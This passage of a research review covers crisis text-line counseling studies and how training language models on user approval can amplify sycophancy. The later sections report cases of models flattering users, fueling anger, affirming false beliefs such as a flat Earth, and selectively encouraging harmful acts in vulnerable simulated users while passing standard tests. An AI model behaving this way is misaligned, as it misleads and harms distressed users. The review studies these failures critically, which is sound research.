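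Two studies of services for young people give more direct support to emotional language. In *Texting for help*, Sindahl, Côté and colleagues analyzed 102 text sessions that children with suicidal thoughts had with the Danish national child helpline and rated at the end. Sessions tended to have positive effects when counselors showed empathy, discussed the child's feelings or urged the child to confide in somebody, and negative effects when counselors set boundaries. About 36% of the suicidal children felt better immediately. Two weeks later, only 23.9% reported feeling better, and 37.0% felt worse.

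*What makes text-based online chat work?* tested 26 features of helpers' messages in 1,062 chats with people aged 12 to 25 in Singapore. Users were more likely to find the service useful when helpers used emoticons (by 7.3 percentage points), used affective language (6.4), supported the person's self-esteem (3.8) or gave emotional support (2.7). Helpers who used more first-person pronouns did worse. That fits the idea that "you're angry" works better than "I'm angry too," although helpers also write "I" when they apologize or explain a rule.

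The Singapore researchers tested each feature separately, so chat length may explain some of their results. Users found longer chats more useful, and longer chats also give helpers more chances to use emoticons and emotional words. Counting emotional words also doesn't measure intensity, since "That sounds upsetting" and "I'm furious for you" each contain one. Users found about 85% of chats useful both with emotionally expressive helpers and with helpers who mainly asked questions, compared with 75% for the typical style.

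### Training counselors to draw out reasons for change

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether changing how counselors at the Dutch helpline talk improves the scores. Fifty-five counselors first used the helpline's usual method, which goes from building rapport and clarifying the person's story to setting a goal and working it out. They then took about seven hours of workshops in motivational interviewing, with optional coaching afterwards, and used that style instead. The analysis covered 756 people who answered the questions before and after a chat.

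Scores improved by about the same amount with both methods. The urge to kill oneself fell by 1.49 points on a seven-point scale under the usual method, and the change after training differed from that by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30). The interval excludes an extra improvement of more than about a quarter of a point. The other eight measures showed no significant difference either.

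The counselors had learned the techniques of motivational interviewing. About 93% of their responses were consistent with the method, and about 90% of their reflections were complex, meaning they added meaning to what the person said instead of repeating it. But the method is supposed to work by getting people to voice their own reasons for change, and only about 40% of visitors' statements for or against change favored it, far below a benchmark of 78% from other settings. Janssen and colleagues think the counselors needed more training, or that a single chat left too little time. They also note that people in an emergency may naturally express fewer positive thoughts.

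Skilled reflection may still help despite this result. The researchers coded only the chats that came after training, so nobody knows whether counselors reflected more than before. The usual method already included rapport and goals, which made the two conditions similar. Visitors were not randomly assigned, and the two sets of chats took place in different seasons. The trial does show that teaching counselors a respected style does not guarantee better outcomes, even though the ASIST course had improved outcomes on the telephone.

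### Findings that recur

The studies cover five countries besides Australia, and their outcome measures have different weaknesses, so when several of them support the same behavior, that result is less likely to be an artifact of one service or survey.

| Behavior | Studies that support it | Outcomes used |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a strength or positive step | Salmi and colleagues (Netherlands), Côté and Mishara (Canada), *What makes text-based online chat work?* (Singapore) | Scores before and after, assessed effects of the exchange, perceived usefulness |
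| Replying specifically instead of with stock text | Althoff and colleagues (US), Salmi and colleagues (Netherlands), LaForge and colleagues (US) | Feeling better, scores before and after, interviews |
| Moving on to solutions | Althoff and colleagues (US), Cox and colleagues (Canada), Salmi and colleagues (Netherlands) | Feeling better, coders' judgment, scores before and after |
| Addressing feelings and what the person has said | Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (US), Sindahl and colleagues (Denmark), *What makes text-based online chat work?* (Singapore) | Perceived helpfulness, children's own ratings, perceived usefulness |

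The evidence for addressing feelings comes mostly from people's opinions of the conversation, while the evidence for moving on to solutions comes from how they felt or seemed afterwards. Nils and Rimé's film experiment showed a similar split. The split is not complete, since the Danish children's ratings covered how they felt, and Salmi and colleagues' psychologists counted empathy as part of encouragement. The telephone studies also supported problem solving.

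Encouraging a strength has the broadest support. The counselor points out something that the person is too distressed to see. For the employee who wants to scream about the promotion, that might be "You stopped to think this through before answering your manager, and that can't have been easy." This isn't mirroring in any of the senses used here, because it doesn't copy the anger or endorse the case against the manager. Before saying this, an assistant would need to find out whether the employee actually held back.

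## Do counselors who match a texter's words and mood do better?

Many counselors reuse a texter's words or stay close to the texter's mood. Three studies of text crisis counseling have measured this matching directly, and their results appear to conflict. Althoff and colleagues found that more successful counselors echoed texters slightly less, while two later studies linked closer matching to better ratings.

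### Echoing the texter's words

Althoff and colleagues found that the more successful counselors' replies were less similar in wording to the texter's first long message, which usually explains what is wrong. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0% if two messages share no terms and 100% if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Rare terms were given more weight, so repeating "Dan" counts for more than repeating "the". Similarity averaged 11.9% for the more successful counselors and 14.8% for the less successful ones.

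The length of the replies could explain nearly all of this difference. If every term has equal weight and appears only once, the formula is

*similarity = shared terms / √(terms in the message × terms in the reply)*

A longer reply lowers the similarity score even when the counselor echoes just as much. If a texter's message has 12 terms and the counselor repeats two of them, the similarity is 17% for a 12-term reply but 14% for a 16-term reply. The more successful counselors wrote longer replies (15.8 words on average against 11.8) and answered slightly longer messages (12.1 against 10.7). If both groups had repeated the same number of terms, these lengths alone would lower the 14.8% to about 12.0%. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the more successful counselors may have echoed as much as the others and added more words of their own.

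Althoff and colleagues also measured linguistic coordination, which deals with small grammatical words. For one type of word, the formula is

*coordination = P(reply contains the type, given that the message did) − P(reply contains the type)*

where P stands for probability. Suppose a counselor answers 200 messages, of which 120 contain an article ("a", "an" or "the"). If 84 of the replies to those 120 messages contain an article, the first probability is 84/120, or 0.70. If 134 of all 200 replies contain one, the second is 0.67. The counselor's coordination on articles is therefore 0.03. The researchers averaged this figure over eight types of word: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, indefinite pronouns, personal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers.

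More successful counselors coordinated less with texters (0.029) than less successful counselors did (0.032). Overall, counselors coordinated more with texters (0.030) than texters did with counselors (0.019). In other settings, people with more power coordinate less, so Althoff and colleagues suggest that the successful counselors had more control over the conversation. This may have helped them get through its early stages faster.

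A difference of 0.003 is weak evidence for that conclusion. Among replies to messages containing a given type of word, it amounts to three in every thousand, too few for a texter to notice. Reply length may also matter, because a counselor who writes long replies uses an article in almost all of them. If 98% of replies contain one, coordination on articles cannot exceed 0.02. Articles and prepositions also don't convey mood, so a counselor could coordinate closely with a furious texter and still sound calm.

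Echoing also barely helped predict how individual conversations ended. When Althoff and colleagues added the similarity between each reply and the texter's last message to their prediction model, the model ranked a good conversation above a bad one 55.3% of the time, up from 54.6%.

### Separating a counselor's habits from the texter's influence

To judge whether echoing helps, we would want to know how the same conversation would have ended with a different counselor. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, tried to estimate this from existing records because experiments on people in crisis are hard to justify. They identified two sources of bias in such records.

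One is that counselors do not all get the same kinds of texters. Crisis Text Line's volunteers choose their own shifts, and the conversations vary with the time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations at the morning peak and 22% in the afternoon. Texters stayed to a proper close in 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m., against 68% between noon and 6 p.m. The difference between two counselors, J and K, therefore has two parts:

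*J's results − K's results = (J's results − K's results with J's texters) + (K's results with J's texters − K's results)*

The first bracket is the effect of having J instead of K, and the second is the effect of having different texters. Suppose that texters rate 90% of J's conversations helpful and 84% of K's, but that K would have reached 88% with J's texters. Then only two points of the six-point difference come from the counselor. Nobody can observe the 88%, so the researchers needed a comparison in which the second bracket is zero. The service assigns texters more or less at random within a shift, so the researchers compared counselors only when both had worked in the same three-month period, on the same weekday and in the same six-hour block.

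The other problem is that texters influence what counselors write. Counselors write "you're welcome" when texters thank them, and texters who say thank you probably give good ratings, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that counselors should write "you're welcome" more often. Similarly, a counselor may sound cheerful because the texter is already feeling better. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each counselor's habits in even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in odd-numbered ones, so that a grateful texter in the fourth conversation could not affect the rating of the fifth. They still had to compare counselors within shifts, because someone who always works nights meets similar texters in both sets of conversations.

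They applied both corrections to the first 80 conversations of 4,861 counselors. One outcome was whether the texter rated the conversation helpful. Texters rated 29% of the conversations, and 87% of those ratings were favorable. The other outcome was whether the conversation reached a proper close or the texter stopped replying. A proper close was reached in 72% of conversations.

Before the corrections, counselors sounded more positive in conversations that texters rated helpful. After the corrections, a counselor's habit of sounding positive no longer predicted either outcome. The link between long conversations and proper closes also disappeared. That link was nearly circular, because a texter who abandons a conversation cuts it short.

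The link between echoing and ratings was more robust. Counselors whose messages were more similar to the texter's previous message still received better helpfulness ratings, as did those who wrote longer messages. Echoing is probably not just a by-product of writing more, because the relative importance of the habits stayed about the same in a model that included all of them.

The effects were small. Given two counselors on the same shift, the model identified the one with better ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 53.1% for a prediction based on the counselors' own past ratings. For proper closes, the model was right only 50.8% of the time.

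These corrections are the best available for crisis transcripts, but they estimate only what would happen if a service gave more conversations to counselors who tend to echo, not what would happen if it told all counselors to echo more. Zhang and colleagues make this point about message length, which may be a proxy for something harder to measure, such as eloquence. Echoing may similarly be a sign of careful reading, in which case a careless counselor who copied the texter's phrases would gain nothing. Assignment within a shift is also not fully random, because the service gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thinking and lets experienced counselors handle several conversations at once.

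### Staying close to the texter's mood

Buda, Tripodi and colleagues studied emotion as well as wording in *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations* (2024). They work at Crisis Text Line, which asks texters after a conversation whether they believe the counselor was genuinely concerned for their well-being. Of 404,017 eligible conversations from 2017 to 2023, the researchers used 50,000 to fit their model and 10,000 to test it. A language model scored valence from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive).

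The analysis started with 140 features of each conversation and kept 80. For each feature, it estimated an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a texter agreeing that the counselor was concerned change when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Texters were more likely to perceive concern when the counselor's average tone was more positive (1.53). They were less likely to perceive it when the counselor's valence, or how positive or negative their tone was, differed more from the texter's on average across turns (0.66). Buda and colleagues conclude that counselors should stay aligned with the texter's valence.

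This conclusion depends on how Buda and colleagues calculated the difference. An absolute difference is the same whether the counselor is more cheerful than the texter or gloomier by the same amount. A signed difference, the counselor's score minus the texter's, is negative when the counselor is gloomier. They do not state which they used, but the appendix suggests it was signed. It lists the minimum, maximum and mean difference as separate features, and the minimum of an absolute difference would be close to zero in many conversations. They also take a larger difference in reading level to mean that the counselor used more complex language than the texter, which makes sense only for a signed difference.

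If the difference in valence is signed, the two odds ratios may largely reflect the texter's own mood. Behind the odds ratios are coefficients of 0.428 for the counselor's tone (*C*) and −0.422 for the difference (*C* − *T*, where *T* is the texter's tone). If both measures vary by about the same amount, they combine to give

*0.428C − 0.422(C − T) = 0.006C + 0.422T*

The coefficient for the counselor's tone falls almost to zero, while texters who wrote more positively were still more likely to feel that the counselor cared. This assumes that the counselor's tone and the difference in tone vary equally, which they probably don't. If the difference varies twice as much, the counselor's coefficient is 0.217, about half its original size. These figures are only a guide because the model also contains other measures of tone, such as the counselor's most positive message.

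A signed difference also cannot test whether matching helps. If matching were best, perceived concern would be highest when the difference was zero and would fall on either side. A negative coefficient instead implies that counselors seem more concerned the gloomier they are relative to the texter, with no limit.

An absolute difference would be better evidence for matching, but it would still depend on the texter's mood. People in crisis usually write more negatively than their counselors, and when they do, both calculations give the same number. Buda and colleagues acknowledge that counselors may write more positively because texters already feel better. The effect of tone disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' corrected analysis, which makes that explanation more likely.

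There are other reasons to doubt the result. When Buda and colleagues repeated the analysis separately by race and by gender, the average difference in valence was not among the leading features for any group, including the 31,662 women and girls. Related features, such as the largest difference, sometimes appeared instead, so the model may have been selecting among overlapping measures. The researchers had also not yet formally checked the accuracy of the valence scores.

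Matching helped on some features but not others. Texters sensed less concern when counselors wrote much more than the texters did from turn to turn (odds ratio 0.77) or used more complex language (0.90). But they sensed more concern when the counselor was more formal than the texter (1.15). Counselors also did worse when they disclosed something about themselves (0.93) or used "I" and "we" more often (0.94 for each). The Singapore study had a similar result for first-person pronouns.

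Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* draws on a similar analysis, and its first recommendation is to match the texter as much as possible, including in formality and emotional intensity. But it defines intensity as how positive or negative a statement is, which is valence rather than arousal, so the analysis doesn't support answering anger with equally heated anger. Crisis Text Line also notes that it did not evaluate whether the differences are large enough to act on.

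### Does feeling cared for go with feeling less suicidal?

Perceived concern might still matter, because it is associated with relief. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analyzed surveys from 85,877 people who texted the same service. Of the suicidal texters, 46.1% reported feeling less suicidal after the conversation, or about 60% of those who answered that question. Texters who thought the counselor was genuinely concerned had much lower odds of reporting a worse change in suicidal feelings (odds ratio 0.16) and higher odds of feeling more hopeful (7.2) and finding the conversation helpful (23.9). These odds ratios are adjusted for age, depression, anxiety, isolation, the counselor's assessment of suicide risk and other factors.

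| Was the counselor genuinely concerned? | Found the conversation helpful | Felt more hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| Somewhat disagree | 34.2% | 11.5% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 61.3% | 18.9% |
| Somewhat agree | 88.4% | 38.4% |
| Strongly agree | 98.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages in both columns rise with perceived concern, but far more texters found the conversation helpful than felt more hopeful. Among those who were sure that the counselor cared, nearly all found the conversation helpful, while 62.0% felt more hopeful. Texters aged 13 or younger had higher odds than those aged 14 to 24 of finding the conversation helpful (odds ratio 1.47). But among suicidal texters, the youngest group also had higher odds of reporting a worse change in suicidal feelings (odds ratio 1.56).

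Texters answered all of these questions in one survey, minutes after the conversation, so causation could run in either direction. Only 22.5% of texters responded. The survey also left out conversations with fewer than ten messages, in which a poor opening reply may have driven people away.

Even if matching makes counselors seem more concerned, and perceived concern is correlated with relief, matching may not be. If matching correlates with perceived concern at 0.2, and perceived concern with relief at 0.5, the correlation between matching and relief could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.95. For example, a counselor who matched a texter's anger might seem very concerned but leave the texter angrier. To find out whether matching is correlated with relief, researchers have to measure both in the same conversations.

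### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they compared, when they measured it and how they judged success.

| Study | What the counselor matched | When | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and colleagues | Terms in the first long message | Reply to that message | Feeling better | More successful counselors matched less |
| Althoff and colleagues | Grammatical words | Whole conversation | Feeling better | More successful counselors matched slightly less |
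| Zhang and colleagues | Terms in the previous message | Whole conversation | Rated helpful | Counselors who matched more had better ratings |
| Buda and colleagues | Valence | Whole conversation | Perceived concern | A larger difference went with less concern |

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that the studies measured different outcomes. Matching was associated with better results when texters judged the conversation or the counselor, and with slightly worse results when they reported how they felt. The orientation study fits this pattern, since counselors who addressed what texters had already said also received better helpfulness ratings. But the studies that measured different outcomes also measured matching differently, so the table cannot show that the choice of outcome explains the results.

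Timing could explain the conflicting findings on wording. If the employee who lost the promotion has just described the group email, a reply that repeats the description adds little, whereas a longer reply can check what the email meant to them. Later in the conversation, reusing the texter's words may show that the counselor has followed a complicated story. Zhang and colleagues averaged similarity over all of a counselor's messages, so a later benefit could mask an early disadvantage. Timing does not explain the coordination result, which also covers whole conversations, but the difference in coordination is tiny.

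Timing matters even more for mood. In the Hong Kong service, most texters' language became more negative before it recovered, and Mazzer found a small early rise in negative language in the Australian service. A counselor who kept matching the texter's mood would also become more negative before recovering. Near the end, a small difference in valence between the two may mean only that the texter has recovered and both are exchanging thanks. An average over the whole conversation combines this shared relief with any shared despair earlier.

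The average difference also doesn't show whether the counselor or the texter changed. It shrinks when a counselor becomes gloomier, but it shrinks just as much when a texter becomes calmer and the counselor stays steady. *Clients’ Emotional Experiences Tied to Therapist-Led (but Not Client-Led) Physiological Synchrony* found that who led the synchrony in skin conductance was related to clients' anxiety. Researchers could use transcripts to test whether the counselor's valence in one message predicts the texter's in the next more strongly than the reverse, but they would still have to separate the counselor's influence from recovery that was already under way.

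A reply can also match someone's wording without matching their emotion, or the reverse. "You trained Dan, and then you found out from a group email" repeats many of the employee's words without their anger, while "Ugh, how infuriating" takes up the anger but repeats almost none of the words. The first reply would score higher on Zhang and colleagues' measure. Their result therefore supports referring closely to what someone has said, which a calm reply can do, but it provides no evidence for matching the strength of the person's feelings.

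### If matching wins approval more reliably than relief

A service that selected or trained counselors by their helpfulness ratings would then encourage them to echo. Texters would be more satisfied but no calmer, and the ratings would reflect only their satisfaction. The same would be true of an assistant whose developers relied on users' approval. Echoing might still be useful if it kept people in the conversation until they could start solving their problem, but there is little sign of this so far. The habits that Zhang and colleagues measured barely predicted whether texters stayed to the end.

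There is moderately good evidence that echoing a texter's words wins approval. It comes from thousands of counselors, and the result held after correcting for the effect of a positive tone. The evidence that matching a texter's mood wins approval is weak, because the texter's own mood may explain the approval.

The evidence that echoing doesn't bring relief is even weaker. It comes from only 80 counselors, the differences were small, and the measures depend on reply length. No study has shown that matching leaves people more distressed, and none has varied arousal while keeping the wording similar.

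Later research on the same service has not settled the question, partly because of how researchers define success. *Hanging in the Balance* counts a conversation as successful if the texter called it helpful. *Adapting from Downturns* uses a five-point scale that gives high scores when the texter ends up feeling supported and calmer, but researchers would need to measure feeling supported and feeling calmer separately.

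Crisis Text Line may already have the data for a better test. The survey that Gould and colleagues analyzed asked texters whether the conversation had helped and whether they felt less overwhelmed, depressed or suicidal. Researchers could repeat the corrected comparison by Zhang and colleagues with each of these answers as the outcome. If counselors who echo more got better helpfulness ratings but their texters felt no less overwhelmed, approval would not be a reliable sign of relief. If both improved, the conflict with Althoff and colleagues would more likely be due to timing or reply length.

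## What does training on user approval do to a model's emotional style?

Training on user approval can reward replies that please people without calming them. It can also turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model.

### From a rating to a habit

If people approve slightly more often of replies that take their side, the reward model, which predicts their judgments, scores those replies slightly higher. Training then favors side-taking by that small margin in every conversation.

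Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree more. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of approval training.) In an idealized version of the process, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

*probability after ∝ probability before × e^(β × reward)*

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how strongly training favors high scores. Developers usually limit β by penalizing the model for differing too much from its starting version.

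Invented numbers can illustrate this for the employee who lost the promotion. Suppose raters prefer the reply that accuses the manager of hiding behind the email to the calm acknowledgement 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the accusing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the assistant originally endorsed the user's account in 20% of such conversations and calmly acknowledged the feeling in the rest. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of endorsement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

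| Training pressure (β) | Share of replies that endorse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

An assistant that copied the raters' choices would endorse 55% of the time. Strong training raises the rate well above that because the endorsing reply always scores higher, even though 45% of raters preferred the other one. The result also depends on how often the assistant endorsed before training. If it had endorsed in only 1% of conversations, a β of 10 would bring the rate to 7%.

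Some developers instead generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. This can exaggerate a small preference even faster, since only the ranking matters. Suppose 20% of replies are endorsing, and every endorsing reply scores slightly above every calm one. The best of four replies would then be endorsing whenever at least one of the four was, which would happen 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). In practice, replies differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so the effect would be weaker.

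Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. So, at least on factual questions, rewards learned from people's preferences favored correction more often than agreement. However, someone rating the employee's conversation can't look up why the manager sent a group email the way they could look up a fact.

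Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since that person shares any misconception the message contains. This is always the case when a user gives a thumbs-up. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the rater's state as another possible source of bias. Both biases could affect a distressed user's rating of a reply to their own message.

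In theory, developers can remedy this simply by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would return endorsement to 20%. But developers first need a way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues note that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. When a user expresses a grievance instead of a false belief, developers would also have to decide when agreement is wrong.

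### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published April 29, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous." On May 2, it described the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

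The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI also listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" among its behaviors. These seem to include both endorsement and amplification. OpenAI gave no examples or counts, so we can't tell how often the model intensified a user's emotions and how often it only took the user's side.

The tests before launch missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval as the training. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go by the users' reaction. It had no launch test for sycophancy and had not told its testers to look for it. It was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but did not include that research in its launch checks.

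The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to offer some users an earlier test phase. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This revision should help with replies that people regret the next day, but a user can be satisfied for months without becoming calmer.

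The episode fits the mechanism well, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs signal.

### Training directly on users' reactions

Researchers had suspected such a problem for some time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts that Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, and that Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match a user's views. Those earlier studies dealt mostly with stated opinions and facts.

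In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The models learned to encourage them, even when only 2% of users rewarded this, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests found no difference between the trained models and the originals.

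Another language model played the users, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward harmful replies. It does show why developers should not rely on averages. If a few distressed users reward endorsement and the model can identify them from their messages, it could learn to give endorsement only to them. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training, which did little, and filtering out harmful conversations, which often helped but in one task led the model to manipulate more subtly.

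Meta tried this kind of training with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot as a sign of approval. They trained a reward model on a million examples and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million user messages.

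| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The change in style was easier to see, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are also where distressed users are most likely to be.

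Training can turn a harmless pattern in users' reactions into a flaw in the model's behavior. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training made models use the word more often, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. In one example, a trained model answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day.

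In another example, a user said their day was going badly. The original reply expressed sympathy and ended with "What's on your mind?" The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart expressed the same sympathy, but then said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Both trained versions ended about half as many replies with a question as the original model did. Many of the missing questions may have been empty offers of further help. Still, the calm acknowledgement of the employee's anger depends on its closing question, and successful text counselors asked more check questions than others.

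In the best direct evidence on emotional style, training on approval made a model more cheerful and quicker to end conversations. This change neither matches nor amplifies a user's distress. But a heart reaction is an unusual signal because people use it for messages that end well. An angry user might click thumbs-up for quite different reasons.

### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

A developer could also train a model to be warm directly, without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning. The rewrites added expressions of empathy, validating language and a more informal tone. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers.

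The original models had error rates of 4 to 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap also depended on what else the user had written.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
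| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one exchange, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat. Anger did not significantly widen the accuracy gap, so the result applies less readily to the furious employee than to a grieving one. The result also does not show whether the warm models' replies to sad people were more intense, because the researchers scored only whether the answers were right.

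To check whether training itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained each of three models separately on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone suited the subject. Training on the original replies often lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, one model fell from 74% to 65% with either. On school mathematics, the same model fell from 39% to 25% with the original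 replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The original replies are a fairer control than cold rewrites, because a terse style may itself protect accuracy. But Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and the general damage from so much training could hide a smaller effect of tone. Their sycophancy test also left little room to detect harm from warmth, because even before training the models resisted agreeing with the user on only about 4 to 6% of questions.

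Shi and colleagues got a more useful result from a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. One version taught a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for messages that invite agreement, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. With this training, one model's rate of resisting agreement rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. It stayed at 3.7% when every example was warm. Training a model to be warm in emotional support therefore need not make it agree everywhere else, although 9.6% is still very low. The method also sorts messages by subject, but the message about the promotion fits two categories because it calls for support and invites agreement about the manager.

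### How people rate a reply that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what people think of such replies and how the replies affect them. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the endorsing model felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

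Across the experiments, participants also rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and said they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the endorsing model, even though its users were less likely to try to repair the conflict.

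A separate experiment with 804 people varied tone as well as endorsement. Participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that was either endorsing or disapproving, and either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. Endorsement affected how right people felt, their willingness to make amends and their ratings of the reply's quality, while warmth had no significant effect on any of these. This is the clearest sign that agreement can win approval and do harm without any emotional language, and that making an endorsing reply sound cooler would not fix the problem.

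The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so people may simply have disliked being told off. Calm acknowledgement neither endorses nor disapproves, but people may still take it as approval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies that way, and the employee might likewise read "It makes sense that you're angry" as "you're right about your manager." The researchers also did not measure whether anyone became calmer.

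### What approval gets right

User approval is a poor guide to who was at fault in a quarrel, but it reflects many things a distressed person needs. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, although optimizing heavily for hearts reduced helpfulness somewhat. Texters also gave better ratings to counselors who echoed their words, and echoing may be a sign of careful reading.

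The style that people like also seems more restrained than the GPT-4o episode would suggest. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) sorted empathic language into ten tactics and found that models tend to follow a template. They paraphrase what the person said and validate it, then alternate between advice and references to the person's situation. The researchers suggest that training may have led models to an effective set of behaviors. The better crisis counselors do much the same, but with more variety. Stock replies were associated with worse outcomes on crisis text lines, and a user who gets the same sequence every evening may start to notice.

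Developers can also train raters to look for particular faults. This might matter a good deal, since untrained raters tend to miss endorsement. Developers could have raters who did not write the message score endorsement and comfort separately, then reward only comfort. Shapira and colleagues expect independent raters to reduce agreement, but have not tested this.

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models sided with the user in 51% of online disputes where human readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Companies have since replaced those models, which were of GPT-4o's generation, and OpenAI has said that it now tests for sycophancy before a launch. The 51% figure therefore reflects earlier training and is a poor estimate for an assistant released in late 2026.

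### Intensity is still mostly unmeasured

Nearly all of these results concern agreement. People approve of replies that take their side, optimization can strengthen that preference, and Cheng and colleagues measured the resulting harm. Much less is known about emotional intensity. OpenAI reported that its model fueled anger but gave no figures. Han and colleagues measured valence, or how positive the replies were, and only the exclamation marks suggested higher arousal. Ibrahim and colleagues varied warmth, but a warm reply can be either calm or excited.

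The reward formula also applies to emotional intensity, but the preference rates it requires are unknown. If angry users prefer a reply that matches their anger even 55% of the time, strong training would make matching the norm. If they prefer a steady reply by the same margin, it would make assistants calmer than any rater asked for. Developers could measure these preferences by having angry and sad users choose between replies that make the same claims at different intensities. They could then give identical messages to a model before and after approval training, and score its replies separately for endorsement, valence and arousal.

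## How do current assistants respond to distress, and can users tell the difference?

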